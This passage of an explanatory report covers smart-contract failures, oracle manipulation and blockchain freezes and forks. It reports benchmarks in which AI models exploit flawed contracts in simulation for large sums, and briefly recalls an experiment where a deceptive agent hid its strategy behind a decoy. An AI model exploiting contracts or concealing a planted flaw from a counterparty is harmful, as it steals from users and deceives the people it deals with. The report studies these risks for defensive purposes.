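| Input validation | The program accepts an instruction it should reject. | 17% |
| Reentrancy | A new request arrives before the program has finished with the last one. | 9% |

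Reentrancy, the flaw used to take funds from The DAO, is among the best-known mistakes in the field, yet programmers were still making it years later. Price manipulation is partly an oracle failure, since the program may handle a false price exactly as intended. The other four types, about three quarters of the cases, are errors in the terms themselves.

Attackers' median profit was $49,000, and their mean profit was $2.1 million. A single attack brought in $513 million, nearly half the total, and without it the mean would be about $1.1 million. Attackers' profits can differ from victims' losses, and the collection does not include every attack.

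Nobody keeps a matching list of coded agreements that paid the right person on time. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that smart contracts routinely hold more than $100 billion in assets. The thefts in the dataset, over more than six years, total about 1 per cent of that. The comparison is crude because the count of thefts is incomplete and the holdings figure is a rough one for a single point in time, but it suggests that most of the money in these programs was not stolen through flaws in their code.

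A project by Anthropic and the research programme MATS provides a rough failure rate. Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) ran two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on copies of 2,849 recently released token contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two it could exploit, or about 1 in 1,400. If that were the chance of losing everything in a $1,000 deal, the expected loss would be about 70 cents. The true rate could be much higher, because the models surely missed some flaws and the sample excluded contracts with known flaws.

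### AI that attacks and repairs contracts

In the same project, Xiao and colleagues tested how well AI can exploit contracts known to be flawed. They built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Working only in simulation, ten models together exploited 207 of them, for a total of $550.1 million. Some of the models could have learned about the older attacks in training. Among the contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended, the three best models together exploited 19, or 56 per cent, for up to $4.6 million.

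AI models quickly got better at exploiting contracts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in an updated test, for a simulated $35 million. The original attacks on these contracts all came to light in 2026, too late to be in the model's training data.

Defenders can use the same models, but finding and repairing flaws has proved harder than exploiting them. EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tests all three skills on serious flaws that human auditors had reported. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71 per cent for exploitation, up from 33 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best results on a slightly larger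 version of the test were 46 per cent for finding flaws and 42 per cent for repairing them.

OpenAI suggests that exploitation is easier because the goal is clear and the agent keeps trying until it has the money. An agent looking for flaws sometimes stops after the first one, although an attacker may need only the second. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the benchmark's data and found at least four flaws labelled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice.

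The benchmark's makers concluded that discovery, more than repair, was the main bottleneck, as quoted in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026). Huang and colleagues' results point the other way. In *CyberChainBench*, GPT-5.5 scored 37.5 per cent for detection and 43.7 per cent for exploitation, but only 23.4 per cent for repair, even though the repair task told it where the flaw was and showed it the original attack. To count as a success, a repair had to stop that attack and still let through earlier legitimate transactions. Many repairs met only the first condition:

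| Model | Stopped the attack | Also kept legitimate transactions working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped nearly every attack, but they almost always broke legitimate use as well. Such a repair could be as bad as the flaw for someone with money in the program.

Better models will probably improve on these scores, but they cannot repair code that nobody has the power to change. Only 153 of the 541 exploited contracts were designed to let an administrator replace the code, and Huang and colleagues had the data to test repairs on just 94 of them. The 388 contracts without this design would have had to be repaired before release, or users would have had to move their money to a new contract.

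Even when a flaw can be repaired, there is little time to do it. One flaw the models found in the 2,849 contracts let anyone collect fees that belonged to someone else. Xiao and colleagues could not find a way to contact the developer, and four days later a real attacker independently used the same flaw to take about $1,000.

### Smaller agreements between agents

Agreements between AI agents may be quite different from The DAO and Balancer, which pooled many people's money and had to accept requests from strangers. The program for the computing purchase could hold $1,000 for ten days and take instructions only from A, B and an oracle, so it would have fewer ways to go wrong and much less to steal. Xiao and colleagues found that the money an exploit brought in depended mainly on how much the contract held, with no meaningful link to how complex the code was.

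Small contracts may escape attention because finding an exploitable one can cost more than a thief would gain from it. Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1,738 for each exploitable contract it found. At that price, a thief searching thousands of similar contracts, each for a $1,000 purchase, would lose money. If the cost halved, the search would become profitable. Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall sharply because models are becoming cheaper to run and attackers can skip unpromising contracts.

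Small agreements also get less scrutiny. Nobody would pay for 11 audits of a $1,000 purchase. Agents could share the cost by reusing a standard program that specialists had checked, but a flaw in that program would expose every deal that used it, as the flaw in Balancer exposed exchanges that had copied its code.

In a deal between two agents, A and B, the most likely attacker might be the other party. The attackers of The DAO and Balancer's pools were outsiders who had not written the code, but B may draft the program that holds A's money. B could then leave a flaw in it on purpose, much as the deceptive agent in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment planned to hide its strategy behind a decoy.

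A could have its own model check the program before paying in. In *CyberChainBench*, each GPT-5.5 detection run cost $1.30 on average. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 1 program in 200 has a flaw that would cost A the full $1,000. A's expected loss is then $5. If the check catches 37.5 per cent of such flaws, it saves A about $1.88 on average, slightly more than it costs. But A still faces an expected loss of more than $3, and B can run the same check while drafting and keep only a flaw that the model misses.

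## The record of wrong facts reaching an agreement

A program with no flaws will still pay the wrong party if it receives a false report, so A's money would not be safe even if A's model caught every flaw in B's program. Suppose B delivers all 100 hours of computing but the oracle reports 50. The refund line applies, and B gets nothing for $1,000 of work.

Programmers call this the oracle problem. The computers on a blockchain check one another's calculations, but they have no independent record of the delivery, so their checks cannot show whether the oracle's number was true. A program can compare a report with a second report or a limit only if its programmers included that comparison in the code.

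Outside facts reach programs by several routes, all of which have failed at great cost. Data feeds supply constantly changing figures, such as prices. Bridges carry messages from one blockchain to another, because a program on one chain cannot read the other directly. Some programs rely on votes for questions that need judgment, such as whether two governments have reached a deal.

### Prices at Mango Markets and Moonwell

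A lending program needs prices because borrowers deposit tokens as collateral. If the collateral loses too much value, the program lets anyone repay part of the loan and take the collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation.

Mango Markets, a lending and trading program on the Solana blockchain, lost about $110 million in October 2022, although its oracle reported market prices accurately. A trader, Avraham Eisenberg, used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on MNGO, Mango's own thinly traded token. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the oracle's prices, and the price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour. The program accepted one account's large paper profit as collateral and lent him other users' deposits. When the price collapsed, little was left to back the loans. Mango's team disabled deposits only after the money was gone. Eisenberg called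 the trades legal, but US prosecutors later charged him with fraud.

An accurate price can mislead a lender. Suppose a program lends up to half the value of a borrower's collateral, and someone deposits a million tokens that trade at $0.10. They can borrow $50,000. If a burst of buying lifts the price to $1, they can borrow $500,000 against the same tokens. If they borrow the full amount and the price falls back to $0.10, the lender has $100,000 of collateral for a $500,000 loan. The price feed reported real trades throughout, but the lender could never have sold a million tokens for $1 each.

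Moonwell, a lending program on the Base and Optimism blockchains, has lost money to a false price feed and to the misuse of a correct one. In November 2025 a feed priced a single token at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that someone began borrowing against that price within 30 seconds.

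The loss in February 2026 involved cbETH, a token worth slightly more than one ether. Its dollar price comes from a multiplication:

dollars per cbETH = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether).

One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and ether was just under $2,000, so the price should have been about $2,200. On 15 February new settings took effect that left out the ether price, and the program priced cbETH at $1.12. Automated traders could then repay roughly $1 of a borrower's debt and take a whole cbETH. Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, counted 1,096 cbETH taken this way, worth $2.44 million (Cryptonewz, 2026). Other users borrowed cbETH against very little collateral. The program ended up with $1.78 million in unpaid loans.

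Anthias Labs cut the limit on new cbETH borrowing to almost nothing within four minutes, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account of the incident. But liquidations continued because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that a later plan to compensate the 181 affected users drew on Moonwell's treasury and future income.

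The evidence does not show that an AI model caused the error, though some reports say it did. The record of the code change lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. But Rekt's list of the model's contributions, mostly small checks and tidying, does not include the missing multiplication, even though the article elsewhere blames the model. One contribution was a test that the price was above zero, which $1.12 passes. Claude did not flag the mistake, and neither did the human reviewers or GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool that also reviewed the change. The change then won 99.1 per cent of the vote. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. The auditor still criticized the project's testing. A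 simple comparison with the market price would have caught the error.

### The forged message at KelpDAO

Kelp, also known as KelpDAO, issues a token called rsETH that represents deposited ether. When holders move rsETH from Ethereum to another blockchain, a program on Ethereum keeps the original tokens and the holders use copies on the other chain. The program releases the originals when it receives a message that the same number of copies has been taken out of circulation.

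On 18 April 2026 the program received a message that 116,500 rsETH had gone out of circulation on a blockchain called Unichain. Nobody had sent that message from Unichain, but the program released the tokens, worth about $292 million, to the attackers.

Kelp's bridge ran on LayerZero's software and was set to require confirmation from only one verifier, which LayerZero operated. That verifier read Unichain's records through several servers. LayerZero (2026) explained that attackers took control of two of the company's own servers and flooded the outside ones with traffic, so the verifier relied entirely on the two they controlled. Those servers sent false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The verifier signed the false message with its own keys, which the attackers never stole, and the program on Ethereum required only a genuine signature.

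Anyone who compared the two blockchains could see the forgery. BlockSec, a security firm, found that the Ethereum side had accepted message 308 from Unichain, while Unichain's record stopped at 307. The program on Ethereum had no access to that record.

Nobody can pause LayerZero's core program, but Kelp paused its own contracts within 46 minutes. By Kelp's account, this stopped an attempt to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $95 million. The pause came too late to prevent the first theft, but some of the proceeds were later frozen on another blockchain, Arbitrum.

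The attackers had meanwhile deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH in Aave, a large lending program, and borrowed $190 million of ether against it. OpenZeppelin notes that Aave's contracts also worked as written, and estimates Aave's possible losses at $123 million to $230 million. Because of one false message, Aave's lenders, who were not parties to Kelp's bridge, were left with collateral that nothing backed.

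The two companies disagreed about who had chosen to rely on a single verifier. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, blamed Kelp for ignoring advice to use several. Kelp replied that one verifier was LayerZero's default and that LayerZero had confirmed it was appropriate. Kelp cited an analysis in which 47 per cent of about 2,665 active applications used the same setup, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). In May LayerZero admitted that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers, but it also stated in its full report that Kelp had once required two verifiers before switching to one.

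That setting was one of the most important terms of the agreement because it determined how much evidence the program needed before releasing the money. But an ordinary audit would probably not have covered it. OpenZeppelin, which sells both audits and broader reviews, says audits examine a contract's code and typically leave out how a project configures outside services.

### The vote on a minerals deal

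Polymarket is a site where people bet on future events, and a program holds the stakes and pays the winners. In March 2025 people had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The market paid out on "yes", although the two governments were still negotiating, had announced no agreement, and did not sign one until 30 April.

The answer came from UMA, a system that relies on people to report facts. Anyone can propose an answer by depositing $750, and anyone else can challenge it (Cryptonewz, 2025). Holders of the UMA token settle disputes by voting, and those with more tokens have more votes. Someone challenged the "yes", but a large holder cast many votes for it, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

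Many users suspected manipulation. It is unclear from public accounts whether the voters were dishonest or interpreted "agree" to a deal loosely. Either way, the voters decided what the terms meant, as an interpreter would for an agreement in natural language, and the program only made the payment. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes a wider user backlash against outcomes that anonymous traders had argued over in an online chatroom.

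Unlike at Mango or Kelp, people had time to object, because the challenge delayed the payment until the vote. The delay did not help those who had bet on "no". Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

### What the remedies cost

Requiring several verifiers would have made the theft from Kelp much harder. Suppose that attackers control any given verifier 1 time in 1,000, that each verifier is offline 1 time in 100, and that these events are independent:

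| Confirmations required | A forged message gets through | An honest message gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| The only verifier | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50 |
| All of five | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 1 in 20 |
| Any three of five | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Requiring more confirmations protects against forgery, but it also lets more verifiers block an honest payment. Requiring confirmation from any three of five verifiers reduces both risks compared with relying on one, but five verifiers cost more.

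These figures depend heavily on failures being independent. In its first statement, LayerZero described the two compromised servers as independent because they ran on separate clusters with no direct connection. Its later report shows that the attackers reached both with login credentials stolen from one developer. If such a shared weakness lets attackers control every verifier 1 time in 2,000, adding verifiers cannot bring the risk below 1 in 2,000. Extra sources also would not have helped Moonwell if each had supplied the same correct ratio to the same faulty formula.

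Averaging prices over time makes manipulation more expensive. If a price is ten times its normal level for half an hour, in an attack like the one on Mango, its 24-hour average rises by only about 19 per cent. But the average is just as slow to reflect real price changes. An hour after a token loses half its value, the average has fallen by about 2 per cent, and the program is still lending against almost the full old price.

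A limit on sudden price movements has a similar drawback. It would have rejected Moonwell's $1.12, but it can also reject accurate prices during a real crash. The limit can also be wrong. Aave restricts how fast the prices of certain tokens can rise, and in March 2026 a mismatch between two of the settings made Aave price one token about 2.85 per cent too low. The error led to about $26 million in liquidations (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*).

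Delays give people time to notice a mistake. If Kelp's program had held large withdrawals for an hour, the pause at 46 minutes would have saved the $292 million, but every honest user making a large withdrawal would also have had to wait an hour. Moonwell's five-day delay instead prolonged the mistake, because it applied to the correction but not to liquidations. Letting someone correct prices immediately would solve that problem, but that person could also enter a false price immediately.

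How well a challenge period deters false answers depends on the size of the deposit. If a false answer would win someone $100,000 and failure would lose them a $750 deposit, trying it is profitable on average when the chance of success is better than about 1 in 134. A $10,000 deposit raises that threshold to 1 in 11, but an honest reporter must then put up $10,000 too. And if a dispute goes to voters who have money on the result, the deposit may only determine who can bring the question to them.

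Human review is too slow for lending programs, where automated traders can act on a wrong price within seconds. It suits the computing purchase better, because A and B could easily wait another day after a ten-day job. They could also limit the amount in dispute by having A confirm each day's ten hours as they arrive. A false report on one day would then put $100 at risk instead of $1,000, though paying a person to review it could still cost more than $100.

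### How a language agreement handles the same report

An interpreter can question a report that a program would apply automatically. A person asked to approve the sale of a $2,200 token for $1.12 would probably stop, and a person asked to release $292 million could have checked whether Unichain had any record of the message. The side that stands to lose can also dispute the report. In the computing purchase, B could produce its own logs to show that it delivered 100 hours.

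Hearing B is useful only if B's evidence is reliable enough. Suppose the oracle is wrong in 1 per cent of deals and B's logs are wrong in 5 per cent, independently. When the two conflict, the oracle is still right 84 per cent of the time. An interpreter who always believed the logs would make five times as many mistakes as the program. B might also have altered its logs, and parties can write evidence to sway a judge model, as the earlier experiments showed. The conflict is still a good reason to hold the money and look for a third source, such as A's record of the results it received.

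The interpreter may also depend on the same source as the program. During the attack, LayerZero's monitoring tools received correct data and so gave no warning, but a judge model that read Unichain through the verifier's connection would have received the forged data. Agents already share sources in this way. Base offers a plugin that lets AI agents borrow and lend on Moonwell, and the plugin takes both interest rates and the user's position from Moonwell's interface. The user approves each batch of transactions once. If Moonwell's interface gave wrong figures, both the agent and the user approving its plan could be relying on them.

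Much of the danger therefore comes from relying on outside facts, and writing the agreement in ordinary language instead of code does not remove it. A human lender might also have trusted MNGO's market price, and people decided the Polymarket dispute. Code made the losses from false reports larger because it released money at once to anyone who met the conditions, with only the checks its programmers had thought to include. A judge model with direct control of the money could act on a false report just as quickly. Moonwell's loss in February was different because the ratio it received was correct. The mistake was in its own formula, which makes it an error in the terms, much like the rounding error at Balancer.

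## Attempts to reverse coded outcomes

Once a program has paid the wrong person, its code rarely includes a way to get the money back. The victims can still ask the people who run the blockchain for help, since together they can block a thief's account or change its balance. These operators have tried this or refused to after losses ranging from a few million dollars to several billion.

The five questions about correction apply to each case: who could act, how quickly, how much they recovered, whose consent they needed, and what else they could do with the same power.

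### Freezing, forking and rolling back

A freeze stops assets from moving but does not determine who should get them. The company that issues a token can often freeze it alone, because the token's program includes a list of blocked accounts. Validators can freeze an account by refusing every transaction from it. They sometimes do this through a soft fork, which tightens the network's rules without requiring every operator to install new software.

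Operators can use a hard fork to transfer the assets by installing software with a one-time exception that moves one account's balance to another and leaves all other balances unchanged. A rollback returns the whole ledger to an earlier point, which cancels the theft and every legitimate transaction made after that point.

Suppose a thief takes $100 from A at noon, and at one o'clock C pays D $40 for a meal:

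| Response | The stolen $100 | C's payment to D |
|---|---|---|
| None | The thief can spend it. | Stands |
| Freeze | The thief can't spend it, but A doesn't have it either. | Stands |
| Hard fork with a one-time transfer | A has it back. | Stands |
| Rollback to noon | A has it back. | Disappears, although C has eaten the meal |

### The DAO and the split of Ethereum

After the attack of 17 June 2016, The DAO's own rules kept the stolen ether in a separate account for several weeks. Ethereum's developers first planned to freeze The DAO's money through a soft fork that would block any transaction moving it. They dropped the plan after researchers found that attackers could use the new rule to flood the network with work at no cost, which left a hard fork as the remaining option.

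The dispute extended beyond what The DAO's investors had agreed to. Supporters of the fork worried about leaving one thief with more than 4 per cent of all ether, because Ethereum planned to give validators influence in proportion to their holdings. Opponents warned that if the network rescued one failed program, it would be asked to rescue others, and that nobody could be certain a program's result would stand if operators could cancel results they disliked.

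Holders of ether voted on the fork in mid-July at short notice. The votes represented only 5.5 per cent of all ether. Of these votes, 87 per cent were in favour, but about a quarter of those in favour came from a single address. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most operators installed the new software, which moved The DAO's ether to a program where investors could withdraw their share. The fork cancelled no unrelated transactions, although people often call it a rollback.

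Some operators kept running the old software, and their chain survives as Ethereum Classic. Everyone who held ether before the split held the same amount on both chains afterward, and the attacker kept the money on Ethereum Classic. Because both chains processed payments the same way, somebody could copy a payment from one and repeat it on the other. Ethereum Classic did not fully fix this until January 2017.

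Ethereum Classic gave a way out to dissenters who objected on principle to reversing the theft, but it was less secure than Ethereum. A chain of this type is safe only while no attacker controls most of its computing power, and Ethereum Classic had much less computing power than Ethereum. Attackers gained majority control in January 2019 and again in August 2020, reversed recent transactions and spent the same coins twice. The first attack caused losses of about $1.1 million, and the second caused losses of several million.

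### The Parity wallets

Parity, a company whose founders included the Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, wrote a popular wallet that required several people to approve a payment. Each wallet held its own money, but to save space, the wallets used one shared program, called a library, for most of their code.

The Parity wallet failed twice in 2017. In July an attacker used a flaw that let anyone become a wallet's owner, and took about 153,000 ether, then worth some $30 million, from three wallets. Volunteers used the same flaw to empty other exposed wallets before the attacker could reach them, and later returned the money. Parity released a corrected library the next day but left the library itself without an owner. In August a contributor suggested a change that would have closed this gap, but Parity considered it a convenience and postponed it.

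On 6 November the user devops199 became the library's owner and then triggered its command to delete itself, which the user described as an accident. The 587 wallets that depended on the library could no longer send anything, which locked up about 514,000 ether, worth around $150 million at the time. Around 60 per cent of the ether belonged to the foundation behind Polkadot, another project of Parity's founders.

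A proposal of April 2018 would have restored the library through a hard fork. The case for it was in one respect stronger than the case for rescuing The DAO, because nobody had stolen the ether and giving the owners access would have taken nothing from anyone else. But it was also less urgent, since there was no thief to stop and no deadline. Opponents objected to changing the network's rules to repair a company's mistake, especially a company with so much influence over Ethereum, and feared another split. In a vote weighted by holdings, 55 per cent were against and 39 per cent in favour. Parity said that it would not split the chain over the proposal. The ether remains on the ledger, but nobody can move it.

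### Validators on three smaller chains

Cetus was the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. On 22 May 2025 an attacker exploited an arithmetic flaw in its code and took about $223 million. The attacker moved around $60 million to Ethereum, but within hours Sui's validators began refusing transactions from the attacker's accounts, which trapped the other $162 million. Sui processes a transaction only if validators with two thirds of the deposited tokens approve it, so a group with just over a third can block one.

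Returning the frozen money required a change to the network's software. Validators and the people who had deposited tokens with them voted on the change a week after the theft, and votes representing 90.9 per cent of the deposited tokens were in favour. The Sui Foundation, which promotes the network, abstained. The upgrade moved the frozen money, without the attacker's keys, to an account jointly controlled by Cetus, the foundation and a security firm. Cetus reopened in June, using the recovered money, its own reserves and a loan from the foundation.

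In November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding flaw in Balancer's code on several blockchains, and each chain responded differently, which allows a rough comparison. Berachain's validators stopped their network on the first day. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025) quotes a project leader, known as Smokey the Bera, who called the decision contentious but necessary to protect about $12 million of deposits, and who acknowledged that Berachain was less decentralized than Ethereum. The halt stopped the money from leaving, and the operator of a trading bot that had taken it returned about $12.8 million. While the network was stopped, users with no connection to Balancer's code could not make payments.

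Gnosis Chain used a soft fork to trap $9.4 million in stolen funds and then a hard fork to recover them. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* reports the argument over the hard fork. Philippe Schommers, head of infrastructure at the company behind the chain, said that validators had a choice and that the fork left the chain's history intact. He also warned that computers that did not follow the majority would incur penalties. Gnosis Chain validators put down deposits and lose part of them if they drop out, so refusing the fork would cost them more than it cost the operators who stayed with Ethereum Classic. The fork went ahead on 22 December, seven weeks after the theft, and took the money out of the attacker's control.

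Ethereum's operators made no such change, although most of Balancer's losses were on Ethereum. A depositor's chance of being rescued by validators therefore depended on which chain held the deposit, even though the flaw was the same.

### Why Flow dropped its rollback

On 27 December 2025 an attacker used a flaw in the Flow blockchain to create tokens from nothing. *Flow's $3.9M Exploit and the Rollback That Almost Was* (Noda) reports that the attacker made 87.4 billion counterfeit tokens and moved about $3.9 million to other blockchains before validators stopped the network. Flow's developers proposed restoring the ledger to its state before the attack, which would have erased about six hours of transactions.

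Companies that run bridges to other chains objected at once. Alex Smirnov of the bridge deBridge said that nobody had consulted deBridge and that a rollback could do more financial damage than the theft. Suppose a customer had moved $1,000 from Flow to Ethereum during those six hours. The rollback would have put $1,000 back in the customer's account on Flow without changing Ethereum's ledger, so the customer would also have kept the $1,000 that the bridge had paid out there. The customer would have had $2,000, and the bridge would have been $1,000 short. A customer who had moved $1,000 the other way would have lost it on both chains. The rollback would not have recovered the thief's $3.9 million, which was already on other chains.

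Flow abandoned the plan within two days. It kept every transaction, froze the accounts that held counterfeit tokens, and destroyed the tokens on 30 January 2026. Noda, who writes for a company that sells blockchain services, calls the bridges' opposition "a veto". The bridges had no formal vote, but Flow depended on them to connect its users to other networks. Their objection partly protected people whom Flow's own validators might have ignored in a vote.

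### Arbitrum's emergency council

Arbitrum is a layer-2 network, which saves money by processing transactions outside Ethereum and recording the results on it. Holders of its ARB token vote on changes, and a 12-member Security Council can make urgent changes immediately if nine members agree.

The council used this power after the forged message at KelpDAO in April 2026, when the attackers left 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, on Arbitrum. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly altered the Ethereum program that passes messages to Arbitrum and used it to send a transaction in the attackers' name. That transaction moved the ether to a holding address, and the council restored the original program in the same indivisible step.

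The council's report dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but Arbitrum's announcement on X gave the same time on 20 April, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. The 20th is correct, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on 21 April. The mistake probably arose because it was already the 21st in UTC. The council acted more than two days after the theft and secured funds worth roughly a quarter of the original loss.

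The council took the ether out of the attackers' account, although Arbitrum called this a freeze. Only a vote of ARB holders can release it. On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, asked for a vote to send the ether to a joint effort to repay rsETH holders. They changed the plan in May after a court order.

The council used its power again after thieves stole about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. It acted at 8:08 a.m. on 30 October in Hong Kong (still 29 October in the United States), about four hours after the main theft, according to *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒. The council moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB. At the prices in Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written article, these were worth about $31 million, or 0.5 per cent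 of the stolen money.

Companies that issue dollar tokens stopped far more. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze $971 million after 37 minutes and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. No issuer could freeze the thieves' 18,270 bitcoin or more than 420,000 ether, together worth about $2.4 billion. The thieves evidently accepted losses to hold assets that nobody could freeze. *Binance's $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) describes one series of trades in which they exchanged $325 million of Tether's tokens for about $285 million of ether, a loss of 12 per cent.

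Releasing the assets takes much longer than seizing them. The vote-tracking site Goverland lists the stages for such a decision: two weeks of discussion and informal polling, three days' notice, two weeks of voting, and at least 18 days of waiting periods. That adds up to about 49 days. Binance posted its request on 5 November. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour by 2 December, above the required 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, and the waiting periods would follow.

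The vote shows that such a system is an imperfect measure of what the people affected want. Influence depends on how many tokens someone holds, and the thieves had taken 74.6 million, about half the required number. Binance's customers have no vote unless they also own ARB.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who acted | How soon | What came back | Whose consent | Cost or danger to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
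| The DAO, 2016 | Ethereum's operators | 33 days | Nearly all of the fund | Most operators | The chain split in two |
| Parity, 2017 | Nobody | Never | Nothing | Voters refused | None from a change; 587 wallets stay locked |
| Cetus, 2025 | Sui's validators | Hours to freeze, a week to approve return | $162 million of $223 million | 90.9% of deposited tokens | Validators can block any account |
| Berachain, 2025 | Validators | Same day | About $12.8 million | Validators | All payments stopped |
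| Gnosis, 2025 | Validators | 7 weeks | $9.4 million | Most validators, by deposits | Penalties for those who refuse |
| Flow, 2025 | Validators, then a governance council | Hours to halt, 34 days to destroy the tokens | None of the $3.9 million that left | Validators, and in practice the bridges | The first plan would have passed losses to bridges |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | Emergency council | Over 2 days | $71 million secured | 9 of 12 members, then token holders | The council can move anyone's assets |
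| Arbitrum, October 2026 | Emergency council | 4 hours | $31 million secured | 9 of 12 members, then token holders | The council can move anyone's assets |

Speed mattered mainly because thieves can move money to another chain. Sui's validators recovered only what was still on Sui, and Flow's could do nothing about the $3.9 million that had left. The DAO was an exception because its own rules kept the thief's money locked long enough for a debate. Small groups acted fastest. A large group that has to agree before acting will usually be too late unless somebody can freeze the money first.

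### How common these powers are

In November 2025, researchers at the exchange Bybit, which had lost about $1.5 billion to thieves that year, published a survey of 166 blockchains. They found 16 with a built-in way to freeze accounts and another 19 that could add one with small changes. Arbitrum's council had no freeze function and wrote one when it needed it, so a count of existing functions understates how many networks could intervene.

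Control over a network's upgrades helps show who could reverse a coded outcome. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) cites the tracking site L2BEAT, which found that 79 of 83 layer-2 networks give users no time to withdraw before an upgrade takes effect. On those networks, whoever controls upgrades can change the rules around an agreement after its parties have put in their money. On Arbitrum, the council and the token holders share control of upgrades, but networks that reuse Arbitrum's software can leave it to a single owner.

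Most of the exploited contracts in *CyberChainBench* had no administrator who could replace the code. Such a contract can still run on a network with an emergency council that can intervene, so a party that reads only the contract's code could wrongly conclude that nobody can.

An emergency council also does routine repairs. In May 2026 the Arbitrum Foundation reported that the council had fixed a flaw in the contracts that carry out token holders' decisions. No money was at risk, and the repair took almost three days from the first warning.

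### The dispute over immutability

In this debate, immutability means that nobody can change a blockchain's past results. Defenders of intervention start with the victims, who lost money to somebody with no honest claim to it. *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026) quotes the investor Haseeb Qureshi, who wrote after the April freeze that "Decentralization is not a suicide pact". LayerZero and others attributed the KelpDAO theft to North Korea, so without the freeze the ether would probably have gone to a government under sanctions. The council also touched no other user's money and left the final decision to a vote.

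They add that a group can't be neutral once it has the power to act. The developer Lefteris Karapetsas made this point about Gnosis: "choosing not to act is not neutrality". A council that lets a thief leave has also made a decision, and the victims bear the loss.

Critics reply that the power to rescue undermines the reason to use code. If nine people can move the money in a coded agreement, each party has to trust those nine people and anyone who might put pressure on them. Michael Egorov, founder of the exchange Curve, argued that a chain whose council can freeze anyone is "not neutral infrastructure", according to Capozzalo and Russo. This year the council acted against a gang of thieves, but a government could demand that it do the same to a dissident. The council has already used its power twice, so it could not refuse by saying that it was unable to comply.

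The limits on the Arbitrum council don't come from the code either. Its members chose to send the ether to a holding address, but the same upgrade could have sent it anywhere. One reply to the council's report praised the council for acting within a narrow scope. Another, by Robby Greenfield, called that scope "effectively unlimited", which more accurately describes what the council could technically do.

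Honest members can also make mistakes. In *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, the law firm Travers Smith (2026) warns that investigators may trace stolen assets to the wrong person, who could then lose money before a court hears the case. Thieves can target the council too. On 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the KelpDAO theft, attackers took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on Solana. By Travers Smith's account, they had posed as a trading firm, met Drift's staff at conferences and obtained advance approvals from its Security Council. They used those approvals to gain administrator powers and emptied much of the exchange in 12 minutes.

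Suppose a network holds $1 billion and loses 1 per cent of it to thieves each year, and its council recovers a quarter of that, saving users $2.5 million. If somebody who captured the council could take the whole $1 billion, the council would do more harm than good once the yearly chance of capture exceeded 1 in 400. If the council could only freeze money for two weeks, somebody who captured it could cause disruption but could not directly take any money.

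Critics want a delay before each upgrade so that users who distrust the council's plans can withdraw their money first. But a delay would also give thieves time to move what they stole, and victims need the council to act quickly. Letting the council freeze money immediately, but requiring a delay before anyone can transfer it, would preserve much of the protection and the speed. Arbitrum roughly follows this pattern in practice, but its code does not require the council to do so.

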